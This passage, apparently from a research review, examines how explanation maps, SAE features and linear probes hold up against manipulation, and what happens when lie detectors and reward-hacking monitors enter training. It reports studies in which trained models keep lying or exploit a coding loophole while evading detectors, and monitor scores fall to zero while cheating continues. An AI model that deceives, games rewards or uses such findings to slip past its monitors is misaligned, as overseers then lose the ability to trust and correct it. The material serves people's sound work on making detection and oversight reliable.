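Networks with steadier maps are also more accurate than the ordinary network, but that gain comes from weight decay, which many engineers would use anyway. Compared with weight decay alone, raising the correlation to 0.73 lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, and raising it to 0.91 lowers accuracy by about 4.

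These numbers are also weak evidence of how well the explanations would withstand an attacker, because the noise was random. The theory covers any small change, but only where the curvature is low. The Hessian penalty lowers the curvature at the training images but doesn't guarantee that it is low between them.

A more direct approach is to search for the most damaging change during training. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, wrote the general form of this as

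loss = classification error + λ × (largest change in the map within a small distance of the input)

where λ sets how much stability counts against accuracy. Several earlier methods turn out to be special cases. Two new versions beat them on small pictures of digits and clothing and did about as well on three harder image sets. The researchers also noticed that the measured stability depended on the network's random starting weights and on how closely the test attack approximated the kinks in the ReLUs. The second of these is a warning to anyone who reads such results. A poor approximation gives a weak attack, and a weak attack makes maps look steadier than they are, which is how the defence that Carlini took apart came to look so good.

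Training on maps takes a lot of computation because a map is already a gradient, so adjusting the network to change it requires second derivatives. Tang and colleagues avoid this by moving each training image at right angles to its explanation and training the network to give the same output as before. In the worked example, the explanation at (1, 0) points along *x*, so training would compare the outputs at (1, 0) and (1, 0.02) and penalise the difference of 0.02. This pushes the 50 towards zero without computing a Hessian.

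Tang and colleagues tested this against deliberate manipulation. On the pictures of clothing, where each pixel could change by up to 8 percent of its range, the most important pixels before and after the manipulation overlapped by 0.70, compared with 0.48 for a network with softplus units alone. Accuracy fell from 88.4 to 87.0 percent as they strengthened the training. On handwritten digits the overlap was 0.81, compared with 0.68, with no loss of accuracy. Tang and colleagues were testing their own defence, and they used small networks and easy images.

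Adversarial training also makes gradient maps steadier, according to *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), but it did not bring them closer to where people look. The overlap between the most important 5 percent of pixels and the places people looked was 33 percent before the training and 32 to 34 percent after it, depending on the training's strength.

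Stability is worth having, but it isn't evidence that a map is right, since a method that produced the same map for every input would be perfectly stable. In the 2020 experiments, the steadiest maps on the ordinary network came from layer-wise relevance propagation, and their correlation was 0.91 even without a defence. This method passes importance scores back through the layers by fixed rules. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work that found some attractive maps depended very little on the network they were supposed to explain, and a later analysis of why many methods that propagate scores backwards fail tests of this dependence.

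### Guarantees

A proven upper bound on the curvature around an input certifies a limit on how far the map can change under any attack of a given size. In the worked example, *x* outranks *y* as long as 100 × |y| is less than 1, so the ranking is certain for any *y* within 0.01 of zero. Replacing the 50 with 5 makes it certain for any *y* within 0.1 of zero.

It is hard to find a useful ceiling on the curvature of a deep network. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues derived one for fully connected networks by multiplying together the sizes of the weights in every layer. For a six-layer network with weights of size 11 in each layer, roughly what their CIFAR-10 networks had, the formula allows a curvature in the trillions. The average curvature they measured was about 60. The formula shows that smaller weights lower the ceiling, which is the argument for weight decay, but the ceiling is too high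 to guarantee anything useful about such a network.

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) tries to guarantee only the ranking of the inputs and lets their exact scores vary. The ranking is often all a user needs. It too describes training on the exact Hessian as very time-consuming.

Certificates of this kind cover changes to the input, but a supplier can also build a model whose explanations mislead an auditor, for instance by hiding that a credit decision depended on race or sex.

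### SAE features in language models

Text doesn't allow nudges of a hundredth. The smallest possible change is to one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much one token can change the list of SAE features that describes a text. Their main measure was

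overlap = (features on both lists) / (length of the list)

where each list contains the most active features, before and after the change. They tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion, using dictionaries of 16,000 to 131,000 features. The texts were harmful requests, news headlines, sentences with a positive or negative tone, and passages about art or science.

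They began with harmless changes, using another language model to replace one word in each text with a synonym. The overlap fell to between 66 and 73 percent. When they instead chose the token to disturb the features, only 20 to 30 percent of the original list remained. That is an average over every position in the text, so even less must have remained at the most sensitive positions. With one deliberate change, they could also switch more than 60 percent of the individual features they selected, and about 90 percent when they tried to turn a feature off.

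The synonyms never switched any of the selected features on or off. Those features had been the most or least active, so ordinary rewording seems to affect only the ones in between. Part of the drop in overlap probably comes from the SAE's cutoff. The SAE sets every feature below the cutoff to zero, so a feature just above it can vanish after a tiny shift in the activations, much as a gradient jumps at a kink. The overlap measure counts this as a complete loss even if the feature was weak.

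Li and colleagues attribute the changed descriptions to the SAE rather than the language model. For each set of texts, they trained a probe on the model's own activations to detect one broad concept, such as whether a request was harmful. After the deliberate changes, the share of cases the probes missed rose by 4.5 percentage points in the worst of twelve combinations and by no more than 2.3 in the others. The model still represented the concept, though the SAE's description had largely changed.

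This comparison favors the probes, because the researchers chose the changes to disturb the SAE and nobody tried to fool the probes. It shows that the information was still in the activations, but not that a probe would withstand an attack designed against it. The SAE results are also open to doubt. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit makes a small difference to the meaning, but a single "not" can reverse a sentence. A probe for one broad topic wouldn't detect most changes of meaning, so some of the features may have disappeared because the meaning changed. The synonym test doesn't have this problem, and it gives the more cautious estimate of how unstable the features are.

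A larger dictionary doesn't seem to help. In Li and colleagues' synonym test, going from 16,000 to 131,000 features on the larger Gemma model lowered the overlap from 71.5 to 68.7 percent. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found something similar in image models. They matched SAE features to concepts that people had labelled, changed one concept at a time and checked whether the matching features changed with it. Features from larger dictionaries could track these changes less well.

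Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, report a seemingly opposite result. They inserted an SAE into the model, so all later layers received its reconstruction in place of the original activations. Across six models, the median success rate of one strong method for drawing out harmful answers fell from 55 to 19 percent, and the rate for another fell from 19 to 10 percent. SAEs that allowed fewer active features blocked more of the attacks prepared against the unprotected model.

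The two results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Li and colleagues tested whether the description stays the same when the input changes, and Saiyed and colleagues tested whether the model's behaviour does. Passing activations through a few features discards information, including some that an attack depends on, and this can protect the behaviour even if the features change. The model also loses useful information, and how much depends on the layer. Li and colleagues' result is the relevant one for anyone who wants to use SAE features as a monitor.

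### What a probe reads and what a model uses

Even a perfectly stable reading can be misleading, because a probe may pick up a signal that the model never uses. For example, a layer might have two activations, *a* and *b*, where *b* is an exact copy of *a* and the later layers use only *a*. A probe trained on *b* would be completely accurate, but setting *b* to zero would ruin the probe without changing the model's behavior.

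Telling the difference requires intervening. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for truth in an instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then used an SAE with 16,384 features to break the probe's score into parts:

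score ≈ sum over features of (activation of the feature × its alignment with the probe)

Alignment measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's weights. The team ranked the features by alignment and, separately, by a gradient-based estimate of how strongly each one affected the choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

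Next they removed features in groups of 16 and counted how many of the model's answers changed. They also measured how far each removal moved the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
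| Highest by gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features best aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the features high on both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. Someone who explained the probe by listing the features closest to its weights would have picked mostly the wrong ones.

The model still uses the direction that the probe reads. When Tiwari and colleagues removed that whole direction from the activations, 18.1 percent of the answers changed. The mistake is to judge the direction's parts by alignment alone. A feature with an alignment of 1 that is never active adds nothing to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 10 adds 2. The group of features chosen with activation in mind had almost as much effect as the whole direction.

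The intervention also didn't make the model honest. It changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features seem to carry evidence for saying "True", which is different from a mechanism for deception, and calling the probe a lie detector would have hidden this difference.

The result comes from one model, one layer and one task, and some of the differences are smaller than they appear in the table. When the team chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, removing features that were high on both rankings changed 12.2 percent of answers, and removing features that were high only on the probe's ranking changed 8.5 percent. Removing the shared features had the most effect when 96 of them were gone, changing 31 percent of answers. Removing all 126 changed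 10 percent, because the last ones pushed the answer the other way.

### Checks for a defender

Before relying on a probe, a defender should remove what it reads from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The size of any change means little without a comparison, so the defender should also remove an equal number of random features. Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model still gave a proper answer every time, since any severe enough damage will change a model's behaviour. They found that the features best aligned with the probe made up 13.9 percent of the activation's length and the shared features only 5.7 percent, so the shared features' larger effect was not due to removing more of the activation.

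When the test goes through an SAE, the defender needs to know how much the SAE leaves out, because the test can't detect anything in the missing part. In this study, the reconstructions pointed in nearly the same direction as the original activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.89, but still missed about a fifth of the signal by squared error.

Retraining the probe with different settings is also worthwhile. Tiwari and colleagues considered a second truth probe, a standard logistic regression, and found that it was at least 98 percent accurate on its training data however strongly they penalised large weights. But the 30 features it weighted most changed a great deal. The lists for no penalty and the strongest penalty had only 7 percent of their combined features in common. Equally accurate probes can depend on almost entirely different features, so we can't tell from a probe's accuracy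 which features it relies on. The team dropped this probe from the main study for that reason.

To test stability, the defender can reword inputs without changing their meaning and see how often the tool's reading changes while the model's behaviour stays the same. Random rewording tests only the average case, so a second round should use changes chosen to disturb the tool. Li and colleagues suggest using such attacks to find and discard the features that fail.

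A probe that fails the removal test can still flag deception on ordinary inputs if the signal it reads reliably accompanies deception, even if the signal doesn't cause it. But such a probe is more likely to stop working after further training than one that reads a signal the model depends on, because a signal the model doesn't depend on can fade or move without hurting the model's performance.

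## What happens when a detector becomes part of the training signal

A developer with a good lie detector will be tempted to use it in training by penalising every answer it flags. The model can then avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by learning to evade the detector.

### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered this problem first. Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

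A short calculation shows how this applies to a lie detector. Ignoring false alarms,

share of answers flagged = share that are lies × share of lies caught

Suppose a model lies in 40 percent of its answers and the detector catches 90 percent of the lies, so that it flags 36 percent of answers. The flagged share falls to 18 percent if the model lies half as often, but also if it lies as often as before and the detector catches only 45 percent of the lies. The penalty is the same in both cases. If lies also bring some reward, such as a better rating from a user, the model gets more total reward by evading the detector than by lying less.

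*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. A measure may track the goal only loosely, so choosing the highest scores also selects for measurement error. Strong optimisation may push a system into unusual states where the measure no longer tracks the goal, and weaker optimisation may give no warning of this. A measure may correlate with the goal without causing it, as when a probe reads a signal the model never uses. Finally, an agent may deliberately manipulate the measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the researchers did not expect to see deliberate manipulation because they thought their models were too weak for it. But even a weak model can learn to evade a detector if some lies are harder to detect than others and training rewards those more.

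Optimising an imperfect measure can still work. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in the measure's errors. If they are more common in the goal, optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, it becomes useless and then harmful. So we can't tell from Goodhart's law alone whether training on a particular detector will work.

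### Detectors inside and outside the reward

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, distinguishes the main system, which developers will eventually deploy, from the helper systems that train or check it. The paper assumes that every helper has exploitable errors, since nearly all learned systems do. Whether the main system exploits them depends on its ability and incentive. The incentive is strongest when the helper supplies the training signal, because exploiting the helper's errors then raises the reward. FAR.AI rated the risk as high for training on a learned reward and as low to medium for interpretability tools that only check a model, though it called these ratings subjective. This difference in incentive is the main argument for the disputed rule that developers should never train on interpretability tools.

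Even when the reward doesn't depend on a detector, developers can select for models that evade it by acting on its results. They may abort a training run or change its settings, much as researchers can overfit to a test set without ever training on it. Suppose that 10 percent of training runs produce an honest model, 85 percent produce a liar that the detector catches, and 5 percent produce a liar that it misses. A developer who trains once and keeps the model only if the detector doesn't flag it has a 5 percent chance of deploying a liar. A developer who keeps starting again until a model passes will deploy a liar 5 times in 15, or a third of the time.

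FAR.AI also considered a model that has long-term aims and has learned that developers will run a final check. Such a model would have a reason to fool the detector even if developers used it only once. Doing so would be hard, because the model would have little information about the check and no chance to practise by trial and error, whereas training on the detector provides that practice.

### A lie detector that helps with labelling

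*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a setup in which the detector affects training only indirectly. The setup is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. Then they collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

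This process rewards honesty only if the people who compare answers can recognise a lie. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the study, Cundy said that checking one long coding transcript thoroughly could cost thousands of dollars. A labeller who checks less carefully may well prefer the lie, since a dishonest model can claim to have solved problems it can't solve. Cundy and Gleave therefore used a detector to decide who checked each answer. Flagged answers went to an expensive labeller who recognised and rejected lies, and the rest went to a cheap labeller who preferred lies.

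Leading language models of the time wrote the dataset's 65,000 examples. Each example contains a role and some facts for an AI assistant, a question about the facts, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. Training and calibrating the detector used 5 percent of the examples, training the language models used 90 percent, and the final test used the other 5 percent.

The detector was a probe on the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its AUROC was 0.993. The researchers could adjust its threshold to catch anywhere from about 35 percent to almost 100 percent of lies. When the probe caught 68 percent of lies, it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of truthful answers. That error rate rose to 1 percent when it caught 91 percent of lies, and to over 10 percent when it caught more than 99 percent.

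They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, mostly the 8-billion-weight one, in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a fixed dataset of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the model's own samples. The model writes eight answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This lets the model discover kinds of answer that are not in the dataset.

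### What a lie earns

The labelling rule gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a lie with probability *p*, then

average reward for a lie = 2 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 2 − 3p

A lie earns an average reward of 2 − 3*p*, where *p* is the detection rate, and the truth earns 1. Lying therefore earns more when *p* is below one third. A lie earns 1.4 on average at a detection rate of 20 percent and −0.4 at 80 percent. By this calculation, a detector that catches half of all lies should be more than good enough.

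Cundy and Gleave used the same average to explain why a developer would want the detector. Suppose 12,000 of 120,000 answers are lies and the developer can afford 18,000 expert checks. Random checks would catch only 15 percent of the lies, so lying would earn more reward on average than honesty. A detector trained on 300 examples could direct the same number of checks to suspicious answers and catch 80 percent of the lies. Honesty would then earn more, provided the model didn't learn to evade the detector.

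The rewards reached the models as preferences between two answers, and a standard formula turned one into the other:

chance of preferring the lie = e^(reward for the lie) / (e^(reward for the lie) + e^(reward for the truth))

An undetected lie beats the truth with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. For a detected lie, the probability is 0.37 / (0.37 + 2.72), or about 12 percent. The text of the 2025 paper gives about 5 percent for the detected lie, but this is probably a mistake, since it doesn't fit the paper's own formula. FAR.AI's summary of the study, *Avoiding AI Deception*, reports that the truth won 88 percent of these comparisons, which agrees with 12 percent. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same rewards, also agrees with 12 percent.

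### Why the average misleads

The value of *p* is an average over the lies the model tells, and training changes which lies it tells. So *p* can change during training, although the calculation treats it as a fixed property of the detector.

Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of lies, including every lie of a common kind and none of a rarer kind. If training gives a reward of −1 for a caught lie and 2 for a missed one, a lie earns −0.4 on average, but one of the rarer kind always earns 2. If training then eliminates the common kind and makes the rarer kind spread, the detection rate falls from 80 percent to zero, even though the detector hasn't changed.

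GRPO can drive this shift from the start because it compares individual answers. Suppose five of the eight answers to a question are truthful, two are lies the detector catches, and one is a lie it misses. If the reward model has learned the difference and gives them rewards of 1, −1 and 2 respectively, the group's average is 0.625. The truthful answers are 0.375 above the average and the caught lies are 1.625 below it. The missed lie is 1.375 above it, so GRPO reinforces that answer most.

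A detector's average accuracy would be a good guide to its performance in training if its misses were random, since the model would then have no pattern to learn. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this by training a model with 4 billion weights on coding problems, with a loophole that let it collect the reward without solving them. They built artificial detectors by taking correct labels showing which answers cheated and flipping some at random. Artificial detectors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time stopped cheating at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

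Average rewards also fit the outcome for the 90 percent detector. Cheating earned 3.5 points but drew a 3-point penalty nine times out of ten, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35 percent of the time and earned about 1.25 points on average after penalties for false alarms. Honest work earned more, and no way of cheating was safer than any other. Wong and colleagues conclude that a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training, and that it matters more whether its errors follow a pattern.

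### What the models learned

Cundy and Gleave's results contradict the simple average. It favours honesty whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies, but GRPO produced models that lied in over 85 percent of their answers even when the detector had caught 60 to 70 percent of the lies during labelling. Above roughly 80 percent detection, the models lied less than 25 percent of the time. The researchers looked closely at three of the trained models, using 100 questions each:

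| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model already gave deceptive answers to 22 percent of the questions, mostly those in which outsiders were forcing the assistant to lie or the lie was harmless. A rate of 25 percent after training is therefore only slightly worse than the original, while 8 percent is a real improvement.

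DPO kept deception under 25 percent at realistic detection rates. Even with the weakest detectors, deception never went above 65 percent, according to FAR.AI's summary. These rates are close to what a model would produce if it only copied how often lies won in the labelled comparisons. With 80 percent of lies caught, the lie wins about 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 73, or 24 percent, of comparisons. DPO models seem to have learned how often lies won, but not much about which ones did. However, DPO usually produces less capable models than methods that train a model on its own samples.

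Sensitive detectors most likely worked with GRPO because they left few successful lies to learn from. Among 58,500 training pairs, a detector that catches 60 percent of lies leaves 23,400 undetected, while one that catches 95 percent leaves about 2,900. Cundy and Gleave also trained a stronger reward model, which saw the exact rewards instead of noisy preferences. It recognised about 55 percent of the undetected lies when the detector caught 70 percent, and about 35 percent when the detector caught 88 percent. Over the same range, the language model's rate of lying fell from about 90 to 25 percent. The researchers doubt that the modest change in the reward model's recognition rate alone can explain such a large drop.

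With the stronger reward model, GRPO also needed a more sensitive detector to produce honest models. This is a concern for larger systems because their reward models should need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

### A detector in the reward itself

In Cundy and Gleave's study, the detector always read the original model's activations, even when it scored answers from a trained model. Training could therefore evade it only by changing the text of the answers. If a detector instead reads the activations of the model being trained, training can also evade it by changing those activations while the model's behaviour stays the same.

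Wong and colleagues saw both kinds of evasion when they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe fired. Most runs still ended in cheating. The model first exploited the probe's existing errors, and its activations moved away from what the probe detected only after cheating had become common. A developer who looked only at the finished model would see both kinds mixed together.

They also found that small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating, while larger ones reduced it but went with larger shifts in the activations. The correlation between the penalty's share of the reward and the rate of failed runs was −0.65. At the heaviest setting, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Pressure on written reasoning can likewise make it less informative, though *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found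 some of this loss even in training that put no pressure on the reasoning.

### The KL penalty

Training of this kind usually includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model. In Cundy and Gleave's study, the reference was the Llama model after one round of ordinary training on the preferred answers. GRPO maximised

reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the size of the charge. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference:

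KL divergence = sum over answers of P × ln(P / Q)

Here *P* is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, and *Q* is the probability that the reference gives it. The divergence is zero if *P* and *Q* are equal for every answer, and large if the trained model often gives answers that the reference almost never gives.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the known solution to this problem. In the best possible model, the probability of each answer is proportional to

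reference probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model tells the truth 99 percent of the time, for a reward of 1, and tells a lie that the detector would miss the other 1 percent, for a reward of 2. At β = 0.5, the best model tells that lie 7 percent of the time. At β = 0.2 it does so 60 percent of the time, and at β = 0.1 more than 99 percent. The rewards don't change, but a larger β increases the penalty for departing from the reference model, so the lie stays rarer. These values of β wouldn't carry over to a real run, where the reward model has its own scale.

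The experiment showed the same pattern. With a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, deception under GRPO fell from as much as 95 percent to as little as 25 percent as β, the weight of the KL penalty, rose from 0 to 0.5. With a detector that caught about 91 percent, β made much less difference, since the reward model had been trained on few successful lies. β made no significant difference with DPO. Under GRPO, the KL penalty, which engineers often think of as a way to keep a model's writing fluent, also helped keep the model honest.

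A penalty for diverging from the reference model can keep the trained model honest only if the reference model is honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the final rate of undetected lying depended about as much on the reference model's own lying as on how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies. A large penalty also limits what a model can learn, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of β, the penalty's weight.

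*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail when extreme errors in the reward are not rare enough. A model can then gain an enormous average reward by very occasionally giving an answer whose reward is far too high. This hardly changes the KL divergence, and the model ends up no more useful than the reference model. The two reward models examined in the paper didn't seem to have errors of this kind, and capping the reward prevents the problem.

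### How far the results carry

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in labelling only if it catches more than 90 percent of lies, and combining it with a strong KL penalty and a method such as DPO. Their evidence comes from one dataset and from small models whose developers had already trained them to be honest. They used a fixed rule instead of human labellers, and every comparison was between a truthful answer and a lie, whereas real labellers often compare two honest answers of different quality. They also counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted facts in the conversation, so the study didn't cover lies about things that only the model knows.

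Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger Llama models, with up to 405 billion weights, using a method similar to GRPO. They adjusted the KL penalty so that every model moved about equally far from its reference. With a detector that caught 99 percent of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies was 34 percent in the smallest model and 14 percent in the largest. Part of this difference was there from the start, since before this training the smallest models gave deceptive answers around 80 percent of the time and the largest less than 20 percent.

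Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version of the method that penalises every flagged answer without asking an expensive labeller. Cundy and Gleave had estimated that this could save 48,600 expert checks in their main experiment, but one of their models lied much more under this version when the detector caught 95 percent of lies. They suspected that false alarms had given the model information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't see this effect, even when the detector flagged about half of all truthful answers.

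False alarms are a bigger problem when a detector's training data differ from the data it judges. Detectors trained on a different dataset and applied to the activations of Qwen, another model family, flagged over 30 percent of truthful answers when set to catch 90 percent of lies. In the original method, each of these false alarms would trigger an unnecessary expert check.

Detection also depends on whether the model was told to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected lies that models told when instructed to deceive and lies they told without being instructed. The detector caught nearly all the instructed lies but only 9 percent of the spontaneous ones from a model with 8 billion weights, and 2 percent from one with 70 billion. Many of the spontaneous lies were subtle, and some disclosed almost as much as the truthful answer. *Did you lie?* (2026) similarly found that detectors can do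 much worse on lies that a model learned to tell in training than on lies that a prompt requested. A detector that catches 90 percent of instructed lies may therefore catch far fewer of the lies a developer most wants to train away.

### Telling honesty from evasion

A developer who has trained a model with a detector can't use the same detector to check whether the model became honest. Lies from Cundy and Gleave's trained models almost never set off the detector at the threshold used in training. In the model that lied 93 percent of the time, many lies still scored higher than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector that isn't used for labelling.

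Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, showed that a model can keep cheating even when its monitor score falls to zero. They trained a model on coding problems with a loophole and penalised it using scores from one of two monitors that read its reasoning. The median score ended at zero in all six penalised runs, but the share of answers that exploited the loophole ranged from 9 to 94 percent. Runs that differed only in random seed ended up at opposite extremes. Only tests that were not used in the reward revealed the difference.

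Even an independent check can become less accurate as a model learns to evade a detector. Cundy and Gleave measured lying by using a separate language model as a judge, which agreed with people 91 percent of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared that judge's instructions with stricter ones that also covered misleading omissions. For the original 8-billion-weight model, the judge rated 23.5 percent of answers deceptive under the old instructions and 30 percent under the stricter ones. After the model was trained with a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, those rates rose to 57.5 and 74 percent. A person reviewed the 33 answers that received different verdicts under the two sets of instructions, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the stricter instructions on 28 of them.

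## Training methods that keep a detector working

Four papers from 2026 describe attempts to train a model with a detector and keep the detector working afterwards. Their methods differ in how they use the detector's score to update the model's weights, whether the developer refits the detector as the model changes, and which model's activations the detector reads.

Whether a detector still works after training depends on how much of it the developer is willing to replace. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels. At the strictest level, the developer applies the original probe, unchanged, to the trained model. The other levels allow a new linear probe at the same layer, a nonlinear probe there, a probe at another layer, and finally a separate model that uses only the input or output. If only a new probe works,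 the original probe has already failed, and someone has to notice the failure and fit another probe from labelled examples.

A probe can keep a perfect AUROC and still miss every harmful answer, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks cases. Suppose harmful answers score 2, harmless ones score −2, and the alarm goes off above 0. If training lowers every score by 3, harmful answers score −1 and harmless ones −5. The AUROC is still 1, but the alarm never goes off.

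### A probe as a loss or as a reward

A developer can use a probe's score as a loss, calculating how each of the model's weights affects the score and adjusting the weights to lower it. In this case, the gradient passes through the probe into the model's activations. The developer can instead use the score as a reward, a number attached to each finished answer, and train the model to make low-scoring answers more likely.

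Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 40 percent of the time, and the probe scores that answer 3 and a harmless one 0. The average score is 1.2. It falls to 0.3 if the model gives the harmful answer only 10 percent of the time, but also if the model gives it as often as before and its score drops to 0.75. For small changes,

change in average score ≈ score × change in probability + probability × change in score

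When a detector's score is used as a loss, training can lower the score of a harmful answer without making that answer rarer, because the gradient also passes through the activations being scored. When the score is used as a reward, the gradient acts only through the probability of each answer. The activations may still change as a side effect, since the same weights produce both, but no gradient pushes them towards a lower score for a given text.

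Fel and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared passing gradients through a probe with using the probe only as a reward. They trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed to stop giving harmful answers, using a probe at layer 19. During training, they periodically ran 1,000 held-out answers from a public dataset through the current model and scored the activations with the original probe. When gradients passed through the probe, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while a newly fitted linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. When they used the probe only as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

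A further test isolates the cause better. The researchers added a loss from the original probe on the model's own activations to a training method that scored the text on a frozen copy of the model. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. The researchers ran each setting only once.

A second experiment, run with three random seeds, had a model with 9 billion weights play an arithmetic game in which a forbidden file contained the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15 to 100 percent. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this behavior, and the model solved 96 to 98 percent of the problems honestly. When training passed gradients through the score, the original probe's accuracy, averaged over forbidden and permitted actions, fell from 98 to 57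 percent by update 150. The other versions kept it at 87 to 90 percent, and a refitted probe reached 97 or 98 percent in every case. Unlike the AUROC figures, this accuracy depends on a threshold, so it is a better guide to whether an alarm would go off.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe loss lowered the average harmfulness of answers from about 0.7 to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama, and the best reward lowered it to 0.01 on both. That reward used a simpler direction than the probe, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a reward instead of a loss. Models trained with that reward also refused 14 to 20 percent of the safe requests in a test of excessive refusal, compared with 2 to 10 percent under the probe loss.

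Models can also exploit a reward through the text they write. With much longer training, the models began to produce long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores but were unhelpful. The original probe could still work well on such a model.

### Penalising dependence on a concept

Fel and colleagues also tried penalising how much a model's output depends on a concept, which allows the concept to stay in the activations. A résumé screener, for instance, could represent an applicant's gender without using it. Whether the concept stays readable depends on the form of the penalty. Let *z* be the amount of the concept in the activations and *g* the effect of a small change in *z* on the output. Training can reduce the penalty *g*² only by making the output less sensitive to the concept, but it can reduce (*g* × *z*)² either that way or by removing the concept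 from the activations.

The researchers tested this on photographs in which the background, land or water, perfectly predicted whether the bird was a landbird or a waterbird. At the network's last layer, the original background probe's AUROC stayed near 1 with the penalty on *g* alone. With the penalty on *g* × *z*, it fell close to 0.5, the level of guessing, and even a new nonlinear probe couldn't recover the background. At an earlier layer, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher with both penalties.

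In a language model, a penalty of the *g* × *z* kind stopped preference training from increasing sycophancy, which here means giving in when a user objects to a correct answer. The original sycophancy probe's score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly fitted probe still scored perfectly. Filtering the training data had barely helped, because fewer than 1 percent of the examples looked sycophantic on their own.

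### Refitting the probe as the model changes

The loss that Fel and colleagues tested came from Libon and colleagues (2026), whose *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* had appeared in September. In that method the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the probe scores every token, and training adjusts the model to lower the scores. The probe then trains for a few hundred or a few thousand more steps on a fixed set of labelled answers, using the updated model's activations. For harmfulness this set contained 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. The loss is

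loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL divergence

where *z* is the probe's score, positive for harmful text. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, one with a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and one at −1 or below adds nothing, so training stops pushing on text that is already clearly safe. The researchers measured the KL divergence from the original model only on ordinary requests. It therefore protected the model's general abilities without tying it to its old answers to harmful requests.

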